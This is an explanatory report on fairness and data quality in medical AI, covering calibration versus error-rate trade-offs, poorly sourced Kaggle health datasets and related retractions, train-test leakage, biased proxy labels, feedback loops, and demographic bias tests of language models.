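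A separate threshold for each group can equalise one kind of error fairly easily. Equalising both kinds is possible only if the model can reach the same combination of sensitivity and false positive rate (FPR) in each group. It can't in groups A and C, where its AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.76. To match group C's sensitivity of 50% and FPR of 16%, the hospital would have to discard correct results for group A until it detected only 50 of every 100 ill people in that group instead of 84. This would close the gap without helping anyone in group C.

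Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down. It can also happen less visibly, when a training method reduces the gap by making the model worse for everyone. This looks like an improvement if a report gives only the gap, so developers should publish each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after a correction. Raising the performance of the worst-off group is usually a better aim than shrinking the gap, because levelling down can shrink the gap without helping that group.

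### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Doctors also need to know what a score means. A model is calibrated for a group if, among patients in that group with a score of 0.3, about 30% have the disease. When the disease is more common in one group than another, a model usually can't be calibrated for both groups and have the same error rates in each.

A related conflict is easier to see with yes-or-no results. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 people ill in the first group and 100 in the second.

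| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 67% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag means that a patient is probably ill in the first group and probably healthy in the second. To make a flag mean the same thing in both, the model could flag only 40 healthy people in the second group, which is an FPR of 4.4%. In general,

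FPR = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where p is the share of the group that is ill and v is the share of flagged people who are ill. If p differs between groups, sensitivity, FPR and v cannot all be equal unless the model makes no false alarms or detects nobody.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this conflict in their own results. Their models wrongly called ill young people healthy more often than ill older people. But among patients the models called healthy, young people were less likely to be ill, because far fewer young people were ill overall. The models therefore seem unfair to the young if one compares only ill patients, but unfair to older people if one compares only patients with a "no finding" result.

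Yang and colleagues found that, among their models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The models with smaller error-rate gaps also had worse average F1 scores.

Which fairness measure to prioritize depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. If a model sorts the queue for a radiologist, a missed patient waits longer, so equal sensitivity across groups matters most. If doctors use the score to decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects, overstating risk in one group will lead to unnecessary treatment, so calibration matters more. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* (2025) reports that Paul Yi of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and his colleagues do not expect any single fairness measure to suit every problem.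 They want researchers and companies to publish their thresholds, without which nobody can check error rates by group.

### Moving the model to another hospital

A correction that works in one hospital may fail in another. Yang and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR models on patients from five other datasets. Models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC on the other datasets, but fairness carried over less consistently. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the other datasets. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lung and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

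One of their models, for example, learned "no finding" from CheXpert, where its FPR was almost the same for women and men. In MIMIC-CXR, the FPR rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, so the model missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. The developers could not have foreseen this from the CheXpert results. In the main tests, the researchers merged the five outside datasets, so some of the gaps between age groups or sexes may be due to differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues later found the same problem with race.

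Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before using it outside its original hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and characteristic, the models whose features contained the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps on average than the models that were fairest in Boston. Adversarial training did best among the methods they compared. The direction of this result is useful, but its p-values (one is 10⁻¹¹⁷) greatly exaggerate how certain it is. They come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, and drawing more resamples would make them even smaller without adding evidence.

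The alternative is to adjust the model after it arrives, which is called local recalibration. The hospital runs the model on some of its own patients, compares the scores with their diagnoses, and fits a formula that converts each score into a local probability. If the only change is how common the disease is, the conversion is

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease / original odds of disease)

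In Rafferty and Rajan's data, about 9% of the MIMIC-CXR images from Boston and 2.6% of the PadChest images have the pneumonia label. A calibrated score of 0.30 in Boston corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying by the ratio of the label's odds in PadChest to its odds in MIMIC-CXR (0.0267/0.0989) gives odds of 0.116, or a probability of about 10%. If the hospital in Alicante, Spain, that supplied PadChest used the Boston scores unchanged, it would overestimate this risk about threefold. This may partly explain why many of Rafferty and Rajan's models flagged almost everyone when the thresholds came from another hospital.

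Recalibration takes less work than retraining, but it requires accurate local diagnoses, which small hospitals may struggle to collect. The simple formula also fails if the new hospital's scanners produce images that look different or if its records use a different definition of pneumonia. Using a single conversion for the whole hospital keeps patients in the same order, so it affects who gets flagged in the same way as moving the shared threshold. It can't remove a shift in scores between groups or improve poor ranking within one. To narrow a gap, the hospital has to check calibration and error rates separately for each group, then either adjust the scores by group or find out what else explains the difference, such as age or the type of X-ray.

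## Copied datasets and data of unknown origin

Many researchers download a copy of a dataset that somebody else has altered, and the copy may no longer show which group each patient belongs to. Anyone can upload files to data-sharing websites such as Kaggle, which Google owns, and Hugging Face. Some of the medical datasets there are copies of well-documented originals, while others have no known origin and may not describe real patients.

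### What a copy loses

Suppose a clinic releases 10,000 photographs of moles with a spreadsheet that gives each patient's number, age, sex and skin type, the camera, and the diagnosis. A student who wants to practise shrinks the photographs, sorts them into two folders named "benign" and "malignant", and uploads the folders to a data-sharing site. The copy is easier to use because standard software can read the labels from the folder names, but it no longer includes the spreadsheet. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found in *Copycats* that medical datasets on these sites are often reduced to images and disease labels.

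| Missing from the copy | What its users can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Patient number | Keep all of a patient's images on one side of the split between training and testing |
| Age, sex and skin type | Compare the model's errors between groups |
| Clinic and camera | Check whether the model has learned a shortcut |
| Licence | Find out what they may use the images for |
| Version | Tell whether the labels include later corrections |

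Corrections to a dataset are easy to miss even at its source. The makers of LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, announce errors and updated labels in red type on its website. A copy made before a correction keeps the old labels, and its users may never learn of the change.

A missing age field damaged COVID-19 imaging research in 2020. A review of 62 studies found none fit for clinical use. According to IEEE Spectrum, 16 of them had compared adult patients with healthy children without mentioning it.

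### 640 versions of one archive

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied how widely datasets spread by taking the ten most cited in each of three fields (medical images, everyday images and text) and looking for them on Kaggle, on Hugging Face and in standard machine-learning software. They examined the skin images of the ISIC Archive most closely. The datasets from ISIC's competitions between 2016 and 2020 take up 38 GB on its own site. On 15 May 2024, Kaggle had 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC, which took up 2.35 TB, about 62 times as much. Hugging Face had 27. Several of the Kaggle versions (about 13,000 downloads) listed no source or licence.

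Some of the 640 copies are useful. A few add outlines of the moles, and a smaller version lets people with modest computers work with the data. The study didn't count how many published models relied on the copies, so it shows how far the data spread but not how much harm resulted.

The researchers found similar problems with other datasets. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans. A Kaggle dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, because two unrelated collections share the acronym. Hugging Face had an instance of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation. Everyone who gets MIMIC-CXR from PhysioNet agrees not to share it, so if that instance held the original files, somebody had broken the agreement.

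Some gaps existed before the datasets were copied. Fewer than half of the ten medical datasets had a licence when their makers released them, and only six clearly gave a patient number for each image. Kaggle automatically scores how well users document their datasets, and this "usability" score affects search rankings. But Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect score. The field for a dataset's origin may contain nothing more precise than "uses internet sources".

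People who copy a dataset can also add false information to it. More than a dozen papers since 2023 report that AI can predict a person's blood group from a fingerprint. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), the Kaggle collections these papers used all appear to come from the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which contains no blood groups. Somebody seems to have made up the labels. A model can't learn to predict random labels for new people, so the high accuracy they report suggests that the models found a shortcut, that the results are false, or that the same people's fingerprints were in both the training and the test data.

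### The same patient in training and test data

Patients often have several images in a dataset. ChestX-ray14, for example, has an average of 3.6 X-rays per patient. Users of a copy without patient numbers can only divide the images at random. If each image has an 80% chance of going into the training set, and a patient has k images, the chance that a test image has at least one companion in the training set is

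1 − 0.2^(k − 1)

This is 80% for patients with two images, 96% for those with three and 99% for those with four.

When images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a model can do well by recognising the patient. The shape of the ribs or an old scar may identify someone, and a long-standing disease has the same label in every image. Suppose a model is right on 70% of images from new patients and 95% of images from patients it saw in training. With three images per patient and 96% of test images coming from patients seen in training, its measured accuracy is 0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 70%, or 94%. The developers would report this figure even though the model would be only 70% accurate on a hospital's new patients.

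This leakage between training and test data can also distort comparisons between groups. If older patients return for follow-up scans and younger ones have only one scan each, the leak raises the model's score only for older patients. The test could then show a false gap between the groups or hide a real one.

Developers can cause a similar leak in tables of patient data. Strokes are rare, so many developers enlarge the group of stroke patients with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients by blending the values of similar real ones. *Mitigating Data Leakage and Class Imbalance in Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* tested the effect of this on a public stroke dataset. When the researchers applied SMOTE before dividing the data, blends of test patients ended up in the training set, and the AUROC rose as high as 0.99. It dropped markedly when they applied SMOTE only to the training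 set.

### Two datasets with no known source

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), found Kaggle while looking for data to study clinical prediction models with, but he could not find out where many of its health datasets came from. Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular ones, on stroke and diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026). Each is a table in which every row is supposed to describe a patient. The stroke table has 5,110 rows, with columns for personal details, habits and a few clinical measurements.

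The researchers checked both datasets against nine items in TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, that cover the origin of data. They found no information about when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026).

The datasets' contents were also suspicious. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, they had very few missing values, which is unusual for patient records, and contained thousands of duplicated patients.

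Duplicates are weaker evidence than they seem, because patients can match by chance. If a table's columns allow M equally likely combinations of values, the expected number of matching pairs among n patients is

n(n − 1) / 2M

If 10 million combinations of values were equally likely, chance would produce about one matching pair among 5,000 patients but 500 among 100,000. Real values cluster, which makes matches more common. Duplicates are therefore a reason to ask where the data came from. Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify that either dataset was authentic, which is a more cautious claim than saying someone invented the data.

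Whether the rows are real or generated hardly matters for a clinical model. If they describe real people, nobody can tell which country or hospital they came from, so nobody can judge whether they represent the patients a doctor might use the model on. If a program generated them, a model trained on them has learned the programmer's assumptions about strokes.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from one or both datasets. Their authors worked in 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the studies had no ethics statement. Several papers gave contradictory sources for the stroke data. Two named clinics in Bangladesh, and others named clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization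 or health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

Three models had evidence of clinical use, and these are probably the three that Retraction Watch describes. According to the papers themselves, a hospital in Indonesia would use one model, another had diagnosed a stroke, and the third was being deployed in a local heart clinic. The Indonesian case is weaker evidence because the paper describes only a plan. A medical device patent registered to two Californian universities cites another model. Developers had built 11 further models into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic reported on the study.

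No policy document cited any of the studies, and none of these reports identifies a patient whom a model harmed. Gibson and colleagues worry that poor predictions could lead doctors to withhold a treatment a patient needs or give one the patient doesn't need. The number of studies can't be extrapolated to the rest of medical AI, because the researchers chose two datasets they already knew were popular and undocumented. They are now studying how many prediction models rely on data of unknown origin.

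Journals had retracted seven of the articles by 10 July 2026. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, by the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), reproduces one retraction notice from June. According to the notice, which names both datasets, the editors had lost confidence in the results because nobody could confirm the data's origin or validity. Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, had asked for every article to carry an expression of concern, a public warning that a paper may be unreliable.

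### How papers and reviews make a dataset look reliable

When Gibson and Barnett questioned one of the papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, the paper's corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset to argue that it was a commonly accepted resource. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not show where the data came from or whether they were accurate.

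His reply shows how a dataset can gain a reputation that nobody has tested. One team uses an upload because it is free and convenient, and a second team cites the first team's paper as a precedent. After 25 papers the dataset looks like a standard benchmark, but if each team relied on the teams before it, none of them checked the data.

Review articles can further obscure where data came from. Gibson and colleagues found 86 that cited the models, and Barnett described a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. The systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* included ten articles that used data from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. The review presents this mixture as a sign of varied approaches, and someone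 who read only its conclusions would not know how much of the evidence came from Kaggle.

Reviewers can also expose the problem. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* sorted 169 studies of AI for kidney disease by the source of their data. Sixty had used the same public dataset of 400 cases, or a direct copy of it, so a review that treated them as independent would have counted the same cases 60 times. Those 60 studies, and ten that used other public benchmarks, could only detect disease that patients already had, not predict future disease.

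Graham Walker, who founded a company that makes clinical decision tools, blamed every stage of the process. "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work," he wrote.

### Kaggle's reply

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe their datasets and where they come from. It said that synthetic data are legitimate on the site but are for "benchmarking and development", not for medical research or decisions about patients. It added that the stroke and diabetes datasets did not break its terms of service. When Gibson reported his concerns, a representative told him that Kaggle was working on better ways to mark synthetic data, and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

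Gibson told The Medical Republic that Kaggle had "washed their hands" of the matter. He and his colleagues want Kaggle to remove both datasets, and want journals and repositories to make authors report where their data came from. Barnett also criticises the incentives Kaggle creates by giving rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets.

Kaggle is right that invented data do no harm to someone learning to code, but this defence is weaker for these two datasets because users had no reliable way to tell whether the rows came from patients or from a program. Checking every upload by hand would be a huge task on a site with more than 550,000 datasets. PhysioNet's editors check new submissions and can return them if metadata are missing, but they handle only a few hundred datasets. A practical compromise might be for Kaggle to require a named source, or the label "synthetic", for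 health data only.

Stricter rules need not mean less open data. In Dominy (2026), *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, the data-integrity researcher Elizabeth Green says that locking data away is not necessarily the solution. She cites DermAtlas, an open collection of skin images that helps doctors diagnose very rare conditions.

### Photographs of faces

Removing a dataset may not stop people from using it. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism, labelled half of the children autistic and half not, and uploaded the collection to Kaggle. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* found at least 90 publications that cited a version of it. Many were attempts to train models to detect autism from a child's face.

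Nobody could confirm the labels, because the dataset did not identify the children. Their families probably had not agreed to let the photographs be used in research, either. Piosenka replied to a critic on Kaggle that the images were already public and that he wanted to help doctors detect autism early. But doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and cannot confirm it from a face. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher, told The Transmitter that possible links between facial features and autism are a valid subject of research, because the face and brain develop at about the same time in the womb. Such research would need consent, confirmed diagnoses and photographs taken under controlled conditions.

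Tim Kersjes, who leads research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, said the comparison images came from across the internet, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. A model could therefore take a shortcut and score well by learning what photographs on autism websites tend to look like.

Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users uploaded their own versions, one of which had grown to 3,374 images, according to Smut Clyde. Two copies disappeared from Kaggle only after The Transmitter contacted Google in late 2025.

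Springer Nature searched its publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters and remove the text of all but one. It also alerted other publishers. Medical Brief reports that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers placed expressions of concern on 25 articles. Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley have also acted, but several papers from other publishers remain available without a retraction. These responses came six years after the first upload and more than three years after Kaggle removed it.

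A similar collection supposedly showed 1,024 patients with faces drooping after a stroke, but it included several pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie. Using reverse image search, Barnett and Gibson found that many of the other people had Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that doctors must distinguish from a stroke. A model trained on these labels would learn to classify Bell's palsy as a stroke. *Scientific Reports* had published a paper in December 2025 that used the collection to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. The journal added a warning after Retraction Watch asked about the paper.

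Kaggle removed the collection for copyright infringement in July 2026, only after a Canadian dental journal complained, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. Critics had pointed out the celebrities and the lack of confirmed diagnoses months earlier, so Kaggle's rules protected the owners of the pictures better than the patients whom a model might misdiagnose.

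### What the creators of a dataset can control

Carefully made datasets can also lose their context. For *The Social Construction of Categorical Data*, Willem, Wollek and colleagues (2025) interviewed three of the creators of PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 skin images with details about each patient. Most of the patients were poor, light-skinned people of European descent, many of whom worked on farms in strong sun.

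The creators knew things about the data that a stranger could not guess from the column names. They recorded which countries a patient's parents came from as a rough guide to skin colour, and whether the home had piped water as a rough guide to income. They distrusted the answers about smoking and drinking because many patients don't like being asked about them. The column for whether the mark on the skin was raised is blank for many patients because the creators added it only after a year, when doctors told them that this detail helped to rule out melanoma.

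The team left several of these columns out of its own models but published them in case somebody found a use for them. Its leader, André Pacheco, found it hard to see how the results could apply to other groups, even within Brazil. But when Willem asked whether he worried that developers elsewhere would use the data without knowing the context, he said no. He said the team had released the data to help other researchers, and "we cannot control what people do with this data set".

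The interviews cover three people from one laboratory, so they can't show how common this view is, but they illustrate how much knowledge about a dataset can be missing from copies of its files. Even Willem and colleagues, who studied the dataset closely, mistakenly listed ordinary moles among its malignant conditions and squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, among the benign ones. Someone who finds one of the ten versions that were on Kaggle in 2024 has even less information about the data. One of those versions contained images from ISIC.

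Creators can't control how others use their data, but they are well placed to notice mistakes. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) reports finding three papers that claimed to have tested lie-detecting models on recordings of brain activity from her open dataset, which has no such recordings. A decision to retract came within three days of a public comment. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) recounts how Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who had criticised the autism photographs, recognised her own brain scans in a paper that a journal asked her to review in August 2026. Both discoveries depended on the creator happening to see the paper.

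### Checks that would have caught these cases

Most of these errors were easy to find. Anyone who opened the folder of stroke patients could have recognised the film stars, and a reverse image search would have turned up many of the others. Reviewers could have compared the fingerprint and brain-activity papers with the descriptions of the original datasets, which list their contents. Asking who diagnosed the children would have been enough to reveal the problem with the autism photographs.

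In a tabular dataset, a researcher can count missing values and duplicate rows in a few minutes, then look for the source hospital, collection dates and ethics approval. If the dataset's page gives none of these details and nobody answers an email asking for them, the data may still be useful for practicing machine learning, but not for building a model that doctors will use. Downloading the original dataset, when one exists, is safer than downloading a copy.

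To avoid leaks between the training and test sets, a researcher should divide the data by patient number and confirm that no number appears in both. If the data don't include patient numbers, a program can compute a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hash that appears in both sets reveals a duplicate. Resized copies and second X-rays of the same person have different hashes. Finding those requires software that compares how similar the images look, and even that will miss some.

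All these checks work best against carelessness. Someone who wanted to pass off invented records as real could remove the duplicates and add realistic gaps, and might name a hospital as the source. A journal would then have to ask the hospital whether the records came from there.

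## How biased predictions reinforce biased care

A model trained on past care can carry that care's inequalities into future decisions. Developers may train it to predict something that already reflects unequal treatment, such as spending. Its predictions may then influence who gets tests and treatment, which shapes the data the next model learns from. Doctors may follow its bad advice, and language models may pick up stereotypes from medical text. Researchers have measured the effect of predicting spending in a working health system. Most evidence for the other effects comes from simulations or vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), so it shows more about what could happen than about how often it does.

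### Spending as a substitute for illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. In the best-known example, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than their health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

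Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The number of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker.

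The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination all reduced the care Black patients received. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how sick Black patients were, and a calibration check against recorded costs would have shown almost no problem.

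To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models on the same patients and inputs and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
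| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but that group then accounted for a smaller share of total spending. A health system that mainly wants to cut costs might still prefer the model that predicts spending.

The study is often quoted for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

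In the data Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors' review did little to correct the algorithm. Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enrol those who seemed likely to benefit. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

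The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. They tested the label on existing records and did not follow patients to see whether their care improved.

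This system was commercial and built on private data, so it does not show an open dataset causing harm. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset and their code instead. But anyone who trains a model on public records can make the same mistake, because hospital databases mainly record what staff did. A developer trying to predict how ill patients are might use length of hospital stay or admission to intensive care as the label. Both depend on insurance, free beds and doctors' judgement as well as on illness. With public records, however, anyone can train a second model on a different label and compare the two, which outsiders could not do with the commercial algorithm.

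### How predictions shape the next dataset

Care programmes of this kind increase some recorded costs, such as primary care costs. If the developer later retrained a cost model on the same patients, those already enrolled could get even higher scores. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions affect care and the resulting records train the next model.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill. Past records show twice as many cases in group A as in group B, because doctors used to test group A more. A hospital has 1,000 tests and divides them in the same ratio, 667 to 333. If it tests a random sample of each group, a fifth of the tests will be positive, so it will find 133 cases in group A and 67 in group B. The new records again show a ratio of 2 to 1, which seems to confirm the prediction that group A has twice as many cases.

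| How the hospital divides 1,000 tests | Tests in A and B | Cases found in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past cases | 667, 333 | 133, 67 |
| All to the group with more past cases | 1,000, 0 | 200, 0 |
| Equally | 500, 500 | 100, 100 |

Repeating the first method for years would never correct the ratio, and the second method makes it worse. A hospital that tests only people above a fixed risk score may come close to using the second method if nearly everyone in group B scores just below the cut-off.

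One clue in the records is that 20% of tests are positive in both groups, but researchers can see this only if the dataset includes negative results. In practice, doctors tend to test the people who look most ill, so if a larger share of tests is positive in group B, doctors may be testing too few people there. A hospital could also test some people chosen at random to get an unbiased estimate for each group.

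Retraining can cause problems even when a model works well. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors respond with a treatment that saves the patient. The records then show that a patient with alarming test results survived, and a new model trained on them may learn that those results are less dangerous than they are. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in a 2023 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They held the sensitivity of a death-prediction model at 90%. After one round of retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by 9% to 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. The study measured overall accuracy, not gaps between groups, but a gap could develop if doctors acted on the warnings more often for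 some groups than for others.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also make itself come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on such tumours.

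The numbers below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Survive six months without it | 55 | 20 |

When the hospital treats everyone, 100 of the 200 patients survive. When it follows the model and treats only the slow-growing tumours, 80 survive. But the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more people had died. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would spare the same number of people the side effects, and 95 patients would survive.

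Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC is at least as high after a hospital starts using it as before, and harmful if one group's outcomes get worse. They proved that a model can be both, however accurate it was on past data, so external validation does not rule this out. A model's AUROC can also fall because the model helped patients. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the AUROC will fall. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it.

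The proof covers a simplified case in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues did not identify a real hospital where this happened, but doctors do make this kind of decision, using scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid burdening patients with a poor outlook. If one group did badly in the past because it received worse treatment, an accurate model will predict that its patients will do badly again. Doctors who then withhold treatment because it seems futile will make that prediction come true. To detect this, a hospital has to compare each group's outcomes with what would have happened without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

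### Whether doctors catch biased advice

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to review a model's output before anyone acts on it. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this safeguard in a randomised vignette study. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's predictions. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

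Some of the models were deliberately biased. For example, one predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and another predicted heart failure in patients with obesity. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, so they could have revealed that a model was relying on something other than the lungs.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
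|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows could have been due to chance, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not reduce the harm. The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, though the net effect in a hospital would depend on how often the advice was biased. The clinicians were answering a survey. With a real patient, they could have ordered another test or asked a colleague, but they might have had less time to think.

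Explanations may not help much when the AI's advice is good, either. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement over predictions alone.

Whether a model's bias affects people's decisions may depend on how the model gives its advice. In a 2022 study in *Communications Medicine*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and members of the public to respond to descriptions of men having a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, the participants showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased model recommended calling the police for Black or Muslim men, participants chose to call the police more often for those men. When the same model only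 flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, the participants' decisions again showed no bias.

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed a course on AI received diagnostic advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was free of errors. The errors did not target any group of patients, so the trial is evidence about bad advice in general.

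### Changing only the patient's identity

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, which can include medical papers and patients' notes. Researchers test whether the models have learned stereotypes as well as medicine by changing only the patient's described identity in a case and comparing the answers.

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave 500 invented emergency cases to nine models, most of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each case appeared once without the patient's identity and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income". The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. Differences in urgency were much smaller. Across all the models, describing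 a patient as Black raised the share of cases rated urgent by less than two percentage points.

A larger version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, with 1,000 cases and 1.7 million answers. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI far more often for high-income patients. Telling GPT-4o to avoid bias helped in 67% of cases. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5 on 500 cases. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed to do worse on several measures.

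Some differences in recommendations may be reasonable. For example, mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might ask them about it more often. But the direction of the difference also changes from test to test, which is harder to defend. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 cases of dizziness. This time the models recommended mental health referrals 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients, and recommended slightly more brain scans for patients with low incomes. The gaps were smaller when the case included clearer diagnostic information, so thorough notes might reduce them.

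Language models also generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. The rate at which their answers change is called the noise floor, and a test that doesn't account for it can make noise look like bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured the noise floor of Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they gave it the same case twice, its recommendation for or against a strong opioid changed 17.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% when they also changed the patient's race or sex.

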